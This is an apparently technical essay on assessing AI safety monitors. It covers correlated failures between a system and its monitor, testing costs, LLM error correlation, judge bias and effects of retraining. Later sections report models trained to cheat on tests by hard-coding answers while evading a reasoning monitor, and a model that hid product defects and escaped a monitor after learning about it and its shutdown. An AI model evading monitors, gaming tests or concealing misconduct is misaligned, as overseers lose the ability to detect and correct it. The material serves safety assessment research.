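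The figures from this experiment don't apply directly to a primary system and its monitor, because the two do different jobs. Popov and Strigini, in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, call such arrangements "asymmetric" and describe them as the most popular protection against design faults. The theory of difficulty still applies. If a vague instruction makes an agent more likely to overreach and its monitor more likely to approve the action, the two will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

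### What independence would save in testing

Multiplying failure rates is attractive because testing for very rare failures takes so many trials. A system that fails with probability *p* on each trial gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so an assessor who sees no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing with that confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

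Higher confidence requires more trials. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so Littlewood and colleagues give 4,600 failure-free trials for a failure rate of one in 1,000 and 46,000 for one in 10,000. The trials must also resemble real use, because even three million easy cases would reveal little about a system that fails mostly in fog.

A monitor appears to reduce the amount of testing needed. If the primary system fails at most once in 1,000 tasks and the monitor misses at most one in 1,000 of those failures, harm occurs at most once in a million tasks. Testing each claim seems to take only 3,000 trials, or 6,000 in total, instead of the three million needed to test the combined rate directly.

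But the two kinds of trial are different. A trial of the primary system is an ordinary task, whereas a trial of the monitor is a failure of the primary system. Collecting 3,000 failures from a system that fails once in 1,000 tasks takes three million tasks, and the saving disappears. In general, if *f* is the primary system's failure rate and *m* is the miss rate the supplier wants to demonstrate, the monitor must catch about 3/*m* failures in a row. Collecting them takes about

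(3/*m*) / *f* = 3/(*mf*)

tasks. Since *mf* is the harm rate, this is the same number of tasks that the supplier would need to test the complete system directly.

Improving the primary system makes the supplier wait even longer for each failure on which to test the monitor. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 tasks has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure, so one that passes the first test probably fails less often than that.

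A supplier who tests the monitor on 3,000 failures taken from other sources for convenience is again assuming that the system and its monitor fail independently. The calculation then depends on the monitor catching the primary system's own failures just as well, which neither test has checked.

### Generating failures on purpose

The supplier can escape this burden if it can produce realistic failures faster than they occur in use. For a physical system, testers can often go straight to the difficult conditions. In the pedestrian example, the first camera model misses 49 pedestrians in 1,000 images of ordinary traffic but 400 in 1,000 images of fog. Testers can collect its failures eight times faster by photographing only in fog, so long as they also test clear images and weight the results by how often each condition occurs:

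harm rate = sum over all conditions of (share of cases × failure rate × miss rate on those failures).

For each condition, testers have to measure the monitor's miss rate on the primary system's failures. Assuming independence within each condition would be less risky than assuming it overall, but fog varies in thickness, so the failures could still be correlated within fog. The result also depends on how often each condition occurs. If fog is twice as frequent as expected, the harm from failures in fog doubles.

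Simulated drives extend this approach to situations too dangerous to stage on a road. For language-model agents, inserted failures can supply thousands of cases quickly. But AISI found that one monitor's miss rate varied 46-fold depending on how researchers produced the cases, and the calculated harm rate would vary just as much. Generated failures reduce the testing needed only to the extent that the supplier can show they resemble the primary system's own failures.

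### A component that might be perfect

The other way to reduce the burden is to rely on a part so simple that engineers may be able to prove it correct. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) develops this argument from the case of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. The reactor has two protection systems, or "channels", either of which can shut it down. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. It was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary channel is hard-wired and far simpler, so engineers might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

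Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". Perfect here means that it will never have a safety-critical failure, however long it operates. Let *a* be the probability that the primary channel fails on a given demand and *b* the probability that the secondary channel is imperfect. The protection system can fail only if the primary channel fails and the secondary channel is imperfect. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect secondary channel fails every time the primary one does. Even then,

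probability that the protection system fails ≤ *a* × *b*.

*a* and *b* can be multiplied because whether the secondary channel is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. A difficult demand makes the primary channel more likely to fail, but it doesn't change whether the secondary channel's design is perfect. If *a* and *b* are both one in 1,000, the bound is one in a million. Evidence for *b* comes from analysing, proving and testing the secondary channel, so it doesn't require collecting thousands of failures from the primary one.

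The one-in-a-million figure is easy to misread because *b* mostly measures confidence in a design. If the secondary channel contains a fault, the argument's best bound is the primary channel's one in 1,000, and every plant with that design has the same fault.

The assessor's doubts about the two channels may also be connected, for example if both channels follow the same mistaken safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability *C* that something common to both channels makes them fail, so the bound is about *C* + *ab*. They suggest one in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for *C*, in line with a limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for such claims. With the earlier figures, the bound rises from one in a million to 11 in a million, 10 of which come from *C*. Connected doubts remain a difficulty in later work, such as the analysis of "quasi-perfect"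 channels by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005 had this kind of problem. Two of its engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault in the fuel-control computer in charge kept its commands from reaching the pumps. The aircraft had a separate low-fuel alarm, but its designers had programmed the warning computer to ignore that alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. The alarm therefore depended on a correct diagnosis of the computers it was meant to back up.

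Littlewood and Rushby also apply their argument to monitors. The rate of unsafe failures that a simple, formally verified monitor lets through is at most the primary system's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus an allowance for shared parts such as sensors. If that probability were one in 1,000, the monitor would greatly reduce the risk. False alarms need a separate calculation because the monitor introduces them, and one at the wrong moment can be dangerous.

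A proof also covers only the rule that the engineers wrote down. On an American Airlines flight in 1997, a monitor treated any reported roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered an automatic reset. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had applied its rule correctly, so a proof of its software would not have prevented the error. How well a rule identifies the real danger varies, and assessors have to measure it by testing.

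The argument suits the rover's braking rule much better than a learned monitor. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, doubt that a perfect or even possibly perfect learned model exists for any real-world application, because failures are too easy to find. A single confirmed miss rules out perfection, and Anthropic's agent monitor missed 9 of 52 dangerous actions, so *b* is 1 and the bound is the agent's own failure rate. The monitor still prevents a lot of harm, but the supplier has to show this by measuring coverage.

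This is practical for a modest claim. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 10% of an agent's failures requires the monitor to catch about 30 in a row. An agent that fails once in 100 tasks will fail 30 times in about 3,000 tasks. Showing that the monitor misses fewer than one failure in 1,000 would take about 300,000 tasks.

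## Measuring whether learned models make the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs, but researchers who study language models can compare hundreds of models, because several public leaderboards record how each model answered each question. Their results matter for choosing a monitor. Developers often build monitors from their own models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn note. Using another company's model instead is a fairly weak remedy, partly because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes and partly because they may read the same wrong information.

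### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the team counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

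Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that both missed a question would give the same wrong answer a third of the time if they chose among those options at random. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, random choice would produce 12.7% agreement, and the average pair agreed 42% of the time. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Those were about 22% of all questions. A buyer who paired these two models because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing on questions like these.

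The 60% figure shows that the models' errors coincide, but not why. Some wrong answers are more likely than others, so two models can agree more often than random choice would predict even if they have nothing in common except the question. For example, both could choose the result of a common arithmetic slip.

To look for causes, Kim and colleagues estimated how agreement varied with the features of each pair. On the Hugging Face data, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. On HELM, where the architecture of many models is secret, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, and two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models. The measured features explained between 34%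 and 61% of the variation between pairs, so agreement still depends a good deal on the particular pair.

### Why better models share more mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. They look alike on 82% of questions simply because they are accurate. The team's measure, CAPA, removes this effect:

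CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each chose at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies, if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are right on 80% and 70% of four-option questions. By chance, both would be right on 56% (0.8 × 0.7) and both would choose the same wrong option on 2% (0.2 × 0.3 × ⅓), so chance agreement is 58%. If observed agreement is 72%, CAPA is (0.72 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.33, compared with 0 for unrelated models.

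Goel and colleagues report that CAPA rose as leading models became more capable. Part of the reason is probably that strong models mostly miss questions that are hard for all models, while weak models also miss many easy questions, and which ones they miss varies from model to model.

Mistakes in the answer keys would have a similar effect. If 5% of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and it shares all its supposed errors with every other perfect model. Both studies also examined models that are now well behind the best ones, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

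Joint failures can become rarer even as the correlation between two models' errors rises. Two models that are each wrong on 30% of cases, with an error correlation of 0.3, fail together on 15.3% of cases. Two better models, each wrong on 10% with a correlation of 0.5, fail together on only 5.5%. But the second model in the better pair misses 55% of the first one's errors, compared with 51% in the weaker pair. If the second model monitors the first, upgrading both makes the system safer but the monitor slightly less useful as a check.

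### Models as judges of other models

Correlated errors also distort the grades that one model gives another. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the judge is wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions and the model under test is wrong on 300. Both are wrong on 150, and on 90 of those they give the same wrong answer, which the judge marks as correct. The judge also rejects the model's correct answers on the 50 questions that only the judge gets wrong. It therefore accepts 650 correct answers and 90 wrong ones, giving a measured accuracy of 74% instead of the true 70%. Used as a monitor, the judge would miss 30% of the model's errors. For a better model,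 wrong on only 100 questions, the judge would reject more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones, so the measured accuracy would be too low.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without reference answers. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges tended to give higher grades to models more similar to themselves. This held after the team adjusted for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

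Leaving models related to the judge out of the test is therefore not enough. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge-model pair against known correct answers, which amounts to assessing the two together.

### Two models judging the same claims

Most monitors give a verdict, such as "allow" or "block", instead of choosing among several answers. Gorbett and colleagues studied this simpler case by giving pairs of models the same claims and counting how often both accepted a false one. The study covered 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five datasets on subjects such as simple facts, popular misconceptions and the tone of film reviews.

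The team also compared verdicts from the model's answer to "Is this claim true?" with verdicts from a probe trained to read a claim's truth from the model's activations. Two models might reach the same wrong answer through different internal computations, in which case probes could be more independent monitors than the models' answers.

Fair comparison required an adjustment. The models said "yes" so readily that both accepted a false claim 30.2% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues raised the threshold until the answers accepted as many claims as the probes did, which cut the figure to 13.3%. The probes still did better, at 9.1%. The joint failure formula separates the rate expected from independent errors from the part that correlation adds:

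| Share of false claims | Text answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Both would accept if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Both accepted | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Nearly all the improvement came from accuracy. The error correlation was 0.25 for the answers and 0.28 for the probes. The probes also had an advantage because the team trained them on labelled claims but used the models' answers as they were. A supplier can reasonably choose a probe because it makes fewer errors, but can't claim that reading activations makes a monitor independent.

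Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. Joint acceptance of false claims hardly changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first type and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second. Two of the five families contained a single, relatively inaccurate model, which could only appear in mixed pairs and made those pairs look worse. Without these two families, the correlation still dropped, but joint acceptance fell by at most one percentage point.

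Individual pairs varied far more, with joint acceptance ranging from 0.5% to 29%. An assessor therefore learns very little about how often a monitor will miss the primary system's errors from knowing that it comes from a different developer, and much more from measuring the actual pair.

Shared training data had a small effect of its own. When Gorbett and colleagues trained the two probes in each pair on separate halves of the examples, the correlation fell by 0.043 for one type of probe and stayed about the same for the other. Joint acceptance did not change. The test separated only the probes' training examples, so it could not remove whatever the underlying models had learned from the same books and websites.

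Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Gorbett and colleagues cite Guneet Kohli's 2026 finding that a panel of nine leading models carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. If every pair in a panel of *n* judges has the same error correlation *r*, averaging their verdicts reduces random error as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges would. With nine judges, this equals two when *r* is about 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.3 independent ones.

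These experiments used fixed claims that neither model had written. A monitor usually reads the primary system's output, and Gorbett and colleagues expect that the two models' errors may be more correlated in that case, but they did not test this.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

An assessor often lacks correct labels for the cases that arise in use. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this by using contradictions. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and ask each model about the two separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models accept both, they must have made the same mistake, and the assessor can tell this without knowing which claim is false.

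Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and on 10 of them both accept the false claim. On 6 of the 10, both also accept the true one. The check finds those 6, so the assessor can state that the models share errors on at least 6% of pairs. On the other 4, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. For instance, they say that 61 is larger and deny that it is smaller. These answers are consistent, so an assessor who doesn't know the correct answer can't distinguish them from answers that are both right.

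When models agree on an unlabelled pair of claims, one true and one false, their agreement alone cannot show whether they are right or share an error. If someone swapped the labels "true" and "false", the models' answers would stay the same, but a correct answer they share would become a shared error. More unlabelled pairs do not help unless the assessor assumes something about which claims are true.

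The check found 30% to 78% of joint errors for the adjusted text answers, depending on the dataset, and 5% to 77% for probes. It finds the fewest in the models that developers would most like to use, because a model trained to be consistent rarely contradicts itself. Finding none is therefore no evidence that two models fail independently. Assessors also need to write the pairs carefully. For an agent's monitor, an assessor might try "the user authorised this deletion" and "the user did not authorise this deletion". If the user's request is so vague that neither statement is clearly true, accepting both does not prove an error.

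Human reviewers can look for errors that the check can't find by starting with the claims that both models accepted with the least confidence. When Gorbett and colleagues ranked claims this way, 23% of the top tenth were false, compared with 10% of accepted claims overall. They also trained a detector on examples of shared errors. It worked well on the kind of data it was trained on but much less well on other data, and on one dataset it barely beat random review.

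### When monitors read the same record

Two models trained differently can still make the same mistake because they received the same wrong or incomplete information. For example, the monitors that Yang and colleagues tested approved forbidden actions mostly because they lacked the relevant rule. A monitor from another company would have lacked it too.

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, separated the effect of shared information from that of a shared model. In the experiments, an agent proposed to pay a supplier's invoice, and monitors approved or refused the payment. A monitor could check the payment details against one of three records: the invoice, the supplier's entry in the company's accounting system, or the supplier's web portal. Zanolini assigned four small open models to each record, which made twelve monitors. Some of the 6,560 test cases were ordinary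 payments, and the others were attempts to get a fraudulent payment approved or a correct one refused.

In about 99.9% of the 3,120 fraud cases, all the monitors that wrongly approved the payment had read the same record. Across all the attacks, whether two monitors read the same record predicted fairly well how often they failed together (a rank correlation of 0.70), while whether they ran on the same model predicted almost nothing (0.01). How often they failed together on ordinary payments did not predict this either (−0.11), so an assessor who measured correlation only in normal conditions would have had no warning of the joint failures under attack.

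The problem remained in a follow-up with stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They gave the same verdict in all 1,020 comparisons, and each was wrong exactly when the record it read was wrong. On this task, using two of the best models from competing companies was no better than using one if both read the same record.

Zanolini proposes approving a payment only if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different records between them. This rule can work better than a vote. Suppose there are twelve monitors, and a wrong invoice leads all four that read it to approve a fraud. A vote is then safe only if it requires at least five approvals. If eight monitors wrongly refuse a correct payment, only four approvals remain and the vote blocks it. Zanolini's rule approves the payment if those four monitors have read at least two different records.

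On new test cases, the rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best voting rule, which gave more weight to more accurate monitors, blocked 7.4%. Both approved about 0.1% of frauds. Zanolini had pre-registered this comparison, fixing the prediction and the criterion for success before the experiment.

In another pre-registered test, Zanolini checked whether any rule could handle every attack in the study without approving a fraud or blocking a correct payment. The result was negative for the twelve monitors. In one attack, ten of them refused most or a large share of the correct payments, and the two that remained reliable both read the invoice. But a wrong invoice could make those two approve a fraud. A rule based only on which monitors approved can't distinguish these situations, so it must get one of them wrong.

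Adding a thirteenth monitor solved the problem for the attacks tested. This monitor was a *rule engine*, an ordinary program that compares the payment's details with the accounting record. In the difficult case, the rule engine and the two invoice readers all approved, so the approvals drew on two records. With the rule engine included, counting records blocked 0.6% of correct payments, while the best vote blocked 5.8%. The rule engine still fails if the accounting record is wrong.

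Zanolini concedes that if all three records were neat tables, three rule engines could do the job without a language model. But invoices arrive as emails, and many actions that need checking, such as a message or a contract clause, have no fields to compare.

The numbers come from one artificial payment task, and the follow-up with stronger models was not pre-registered. The rule also assumes the records are separate. If the supplier's portal and the accounting system take their bank details from the same file, they count as one record.

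### A model that assesses its own conversations

A monitor shares the most with the primary system when the two are the same system. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes probes that come close to this by reusing the model's own activations as it reads a request and writes an answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude monitors its own conversations. After each of Claude's responses, Anthropic's system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused.

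At a 1% false alarm rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The method takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more words. It also improves whenever Anthropic improves the model. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that the extra computation is under 2% and that, in a test of four model sizes, detection rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

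Using Claude a second time, to assess a conversation it took part in, can catch cases where it recognised a request as suspicious but answered anyway, or saw the pattern only after several messages. This is much less likely to help if Claude lacks the knowledge to see that a request is dangerous, because it lacks the same knowledge when it assesses the conversation.

The 78% does not measure the size of this shared blind spot, because it leaves out conversations that both self-assessment and the stronger classifier miss. Suppose users have 1,000 harmful conversations and the classifier flags 900. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 702. It may flag anywhere from none to all of the other 100, so its true detection rate is between 70% and 80%. If the classifier flags only 600, the range is 47% to 87%. Some of self-assessment's apparent false alarms may also be real misuse that the classifier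 missed.

Similar training could hide such cases. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained Claude's self-assessment on examples written by another Claude model, Mythos Preview. Claude may have learned that model's mistakes along with its correct judgements, and a classifier with similar training could accept both.

The 78% also includes conversations in which Claude recognised the harm and refused, so it doesn't measure coverage. An assessor would want the detection rate for harmful requests that Claude answered, which could well be lower.

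Some evidence suggests that self-assessment makes different errors from Anthropic's other tools. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This is a good reason to use it as an additional layer, as Anthropic does. To estimate what all the layers miss, people would have to review conversations that none of them flagged, or insert conversations already known to be harmful.

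Anthropic built this tool to detect misuse by users. If a supplier used it to detect the model's misconduct, the model would have to report on itself. monika_j and Hobbhahn treat a monitor's ability to detect misbehaviour and its trustworthiness as separate claims. A high detection rate for misuse by users would not support either claim when the misconduct is the model's own.

### Measuring a particular pair

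An assessor can begin by listing what the primary system and the monitor have in common. Each shared cause suggests a question for the supplier and an experiment:

| Possible shared cause | Question for the supplier | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Which model did each component start from? | Run the monitor's instructions on another developer's model and compare the misses |
| Training data | Who or what labelled the monitor's examples? | Retrain the monitor on separate examples labelled by people |
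| Inputs | Where does each record or sensor reading originate? | Introduce an error into one input and see which components fail |
| Difficult cases | When does the primary system fail most? | Measure the monitor's misses separately in those conditions |

The experiments matter more than the list of possible causes because they show which causes predict joint failure. For Zanolini's monitors, only a shared record predicted it, although a shared model had seemed equally plausible.

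Both components then need testing on the same cases, including cases where an input is wrong, since results from ordinary conditions may not carry over. The supplier has to justify the choice of cases, as with any test of a monitor. The assessor should set the threshold for accepting actions before comparing monitors, because a monitor that accepts fewer actions will automatically share fewer errors with the primary system. Gorbett and colleagues saw this when they adjusted how readily the models output "yes".

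The clearest report separately counts the cases where both components were right, where only the primary system was wrong, where only the monitor was wrong, and where both were wrong. Readers can calculate the error rates, the miss rate and the correlation between the components' errors from these counts. The correlation alone is not enough, because a weak monitor can miss many of the system's failures even when the correlation is low.

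The assessor can also use the counts to weigh accuracy against diversity. Suppose the primary system is wrong on 10% of cases. One candidate monitor, from the same family, is also wrong on 10%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.36 with the system's. Another, from a different family, has a lower correlation of 0.26 but is wrong on 15%. With either monitor, the system and monitor are both wrong on between 4.2% and 4.3% of cases, because the second monitor's higher error rate offsets the benefit of its lower correlation.

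A small difference between candidate monitors may be due to chance. When two monitors are tested on the same 200 failures, the comparison depends only on the failures that one catches and the other misses. Suppose the first catches 10 that the second misses, and the second catches 16 that the first misses. Two equally good monitors would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time, so the assessor needs to test them on more failures before preferring the second.

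Diversity matters more when the supplier is adding a monitor to an existing one. Suppose the current monitor misses 50 of the primary system's 300 failures. One candidate catches 80% of all 300 failures but only 10 of the 50 that the current monitor misses. Another catches 60% of the 300 and 25 of the 50. The second is the better addition despite its lower overall score, if the supplier can tolerate the false alarms it adds.

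## Reassessing the pair when either part changes

Every measurement of joint failures describes one version of the primary system and one version of its monitor. Developers often replace one or both, and improving the primary system while keeping the same monitor does not always make the pair safer. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) found this in tests on a simulated car, reported in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*.

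### A better driver with a less effective monitor

A neural network controller drove the car. The monitor was an ordinary program that used a laser scanner, which the controller did not have. It compared two consecutive scans to estimate how fast nearby objects were approaching, and braked if the car was getting too close to them to stop in time.

The team saved the controller at five stages of its training and paired each version with the same monitor. It built 2,400 scenarios from 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. Each controller first drove every scenario without the monitor, until the car crashed or reached its destination. The team then replayed the recorded drive and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Otherwise, an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the replay would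 not have tested whether the monitor could handle it.

The second and fifth stages produced the two safest controllers. The table shows how the results changed between them.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, controller alone | Coverage of the monitor | Crashes per km, with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
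| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The later controller was much safer by itself, but the car crashed more often at every level of traffic when the controller was paired with its monitor. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the controller crashed 26% less often alone and 18% more often with the monitor. The 4% rise in the pair's crashes in default traffic could easily be chance, since each figure is based on at most 600 crashes, but the fall in coverage is too large to be chance.

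An assessor who measured coverage at stage 2 and applied it to the stage 5 controller would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four levels. The actual average was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

### How an improvement can make the pair worse

The controller had learned to avoid many of the hazards that the monitor was good at handling. Those that remained were harder for the monitor. The following figures are invented, but they roughly reproduce the results in default traffic:

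| Kind of hazard | Share the monitor averts | Earlier controller, per 100 km | Later controller, per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow car ahead | 90% | 40 hazards, 4 crashes | 15 hazards, 1.5 crashes |
| Pedestrian stepping out | 20% | 10 hazards, 8 crashes | 14 hazards, 11.2 crashes |
| Both kinds | 76%, then 56% | 50 hazards, 12 crashes | 29 hazards, 12.7 crashes |

Coverage can fall without crashes increasing. If the later controller had met only 10 pedestrian hazards, coverage would still have fallen, to 62%, but there would have been 9.5 crashes instead of 12. As long as the monitor handles each kind of hazard as well as before, the pair can become more dangerous only if at least one kind becomes more common. An assessor should therefore count each kind of failure per kilometre or per task, as well as calculate overall coverage.

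Terrosi and colleagues claim to prove only that the effect exists and do not say how common it is. Their car was far from ready for the road, since even the best controller crashed about every 3.5 kilometres in default traffic without the monitor. All five controllers came from one course of training, and another might have produced different results. The simulation also left out crashes that a monitor causes, such as when a car brakes hard and is hit from behind. A controller that learned bolder manoeuvres might trigger this braking more often.

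The study's monitor was not learned, so the study can't show how large the effect is for a learned one. But it shows that using a fixed rule isn't enough to make it safe to assess the monitor and controller separately. The rover's braking rule works with any controller because it provably rejects every dangerous action. The study's monitor prevented at most about three quarters of the crashes, and which ones it missed depended on the controller.

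According to the study, such systems need joint assessment "at every change of the ML component", even though this is much more onerous than assessing the parts separately.

### Using an explainer on a fine-tuned copy

Anyone who retrains a model also has to ask whether its explainer still works. Companies commonly adapt open models, and training a new explainer for each adapted version could cost more than the audit.

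In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's released explainers on twelve such copies. Each copy was one of four open models, fine-tuned to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without saying it. The explainers had been trained only on the original models, yet they named the secret word in 14–27% of their explanations.

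An explainer could have guessed the word from hints in the text, so the team also looked at places where all the copies of a model had read the same text. There, explanations named the copy's own word 12–25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time, a difference that must have come from the activations.

This is encouraging, especially since Donnelly and colleagues reported that tools built on an original model failed on a retrained one. But the secret words were conspicuous, and the fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights. Torrielli and colleagues also did not train a new explainer for any of the copies, so nobody knows how much accuracy they lost by reusing the old one.

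An auditor can reasonably use an old explainer to look for leads in a new version of the system. Before a supplier cites the explainer as evidence, the assessor should plant a few known behaviours in the new version and check that the explainer still finds them. This check need not take much computation. On three of the four datasets in the study, explaining only the most promising 5% of positions in a transcript, chosen by the layout of the conversation, achieved about 96% of the success rate of explaining every position.

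### Changing only the monitor

A new monitor is easier to assess if the primary system stays the same, because the system's old failures are still relevant. The assessor can run the old and new monitors on stored failures and count the ones that only one monitor catches.

Even a clear improvement to a monitor usually loses some of what the old version caught. Apollo found that Anthropic's strengthened monitor caught half of the old misses but lost 2% of the old catches. If the old monitor missed 100 attacks in 1,000, an update with the same effect would catch 50 more and lose 18. If it missed only 20, the update would catch 10 more and lose about 20, making the monitor worse overall. A monitor can easily have a high miss rate for one kind of failure and a low one for another, so the same update could improve detection of the first and worsen detection of the second.

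Stored cases can't show what the agent does after a block, so the assessor also needs some live runs. The assessor needs to recheck false alarms too, because a stronger monitor may also block more permitted actions, as Yang and colleagues found.

A monitor that runs on another company's hosted model can change without any decision by the supplier, because an update to that model creates a new monitor. The supplier should keep the model at a fixed version or arrange to be told about updates before they take effect.

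### Training a system against its own monitor

A developer could use a monitor's verdicts as training data by penalising the primary system each time the monitor flags it. The flags would become rarer, but the system can avoid the same penalty either by behaving better or by hiding its bad behaviour from the monitor.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, produced an extreme example. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write programs that passed a visible set of tests while evading a monitor that read the model's reasoning. The version they selected cheated on 86% of tasks, for example by writing the expected answers into the program, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. They selected it because it concealed so much, so the figures show how badly a monitor can fail after such training, not how badly it usually does.

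Choosing between finished versions has a similar effect, even if no version was trained on the monitor's outputs. Suppose one version fails on 5% of tasks and the monitor catches 90% of those failures, so the monitor flags 4.5% of tasks. Another version fails on 6% of tasks, but the monitor catches only 40% of those failures, so it flags 2.4% of tasks. A developer who releases the version with fewer flags will choose the second, which has undetected failures on 3.6% of tasks, compared with 0.5% for the first.

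A model may also learn concealment without any feedback from a monitor. Anwar and colleagues repeated an experiment in which researchers trained a larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on invented documents. The documents first taught the model to hide product defects from customers. They then described how a monitor read the model's reasoning and how the model would be shut down if the monitor detected concealment. They contained no examples of disguised reasoning. After this training, the model denied the defect in 56% of conversations about defective products, and a monitor caught only 40% of the denials. An assessor should therefore ask whether the training data includes descriptions of the monitor, which is quite possible if the monitor's developer has published them.

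Even training unrelated to monitoring can reduce the information available to a monitor. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for shorter reasoning, a common way of saving computation, its reasoning became less complete. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports a similar loss in models trained on mathematical reasoning rewritten in the style of a persona.

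*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), written by researchers from organizations including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect how well a monitor can detect what a model is doing. The simplest precaution is to keep the monitor's outputs out of the training reward.

That precaution has limits. If a monitor finds that an agent deletes files without permission, the developer can fix the fault much more safely by looking for its cause, such as bad training examples, than by rewarding the agent for avoiding flags. But if the developer repeatedly fixes the flagged faults and checks again, the remaining faults will mostly be ones the monitor misses. The assessor then needs failures found by other means, or a second monitor that the developer has never used.

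### Newer models are harder to monitor

Monitors that read an agent's written reasoning are especially sensitive to a change of model because they depend on the model writing down what matters. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that these monitors did better than monitors that were given only the agent's actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A new model may give the monitor less evidence if it can solve a problem without writing out the steps, or if it can control what it writes.

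In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described leading models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that this control could increase with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, or with training on text written by other models. It also found that better general training and some architecture changes made models better at reasoning without writing anything down. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

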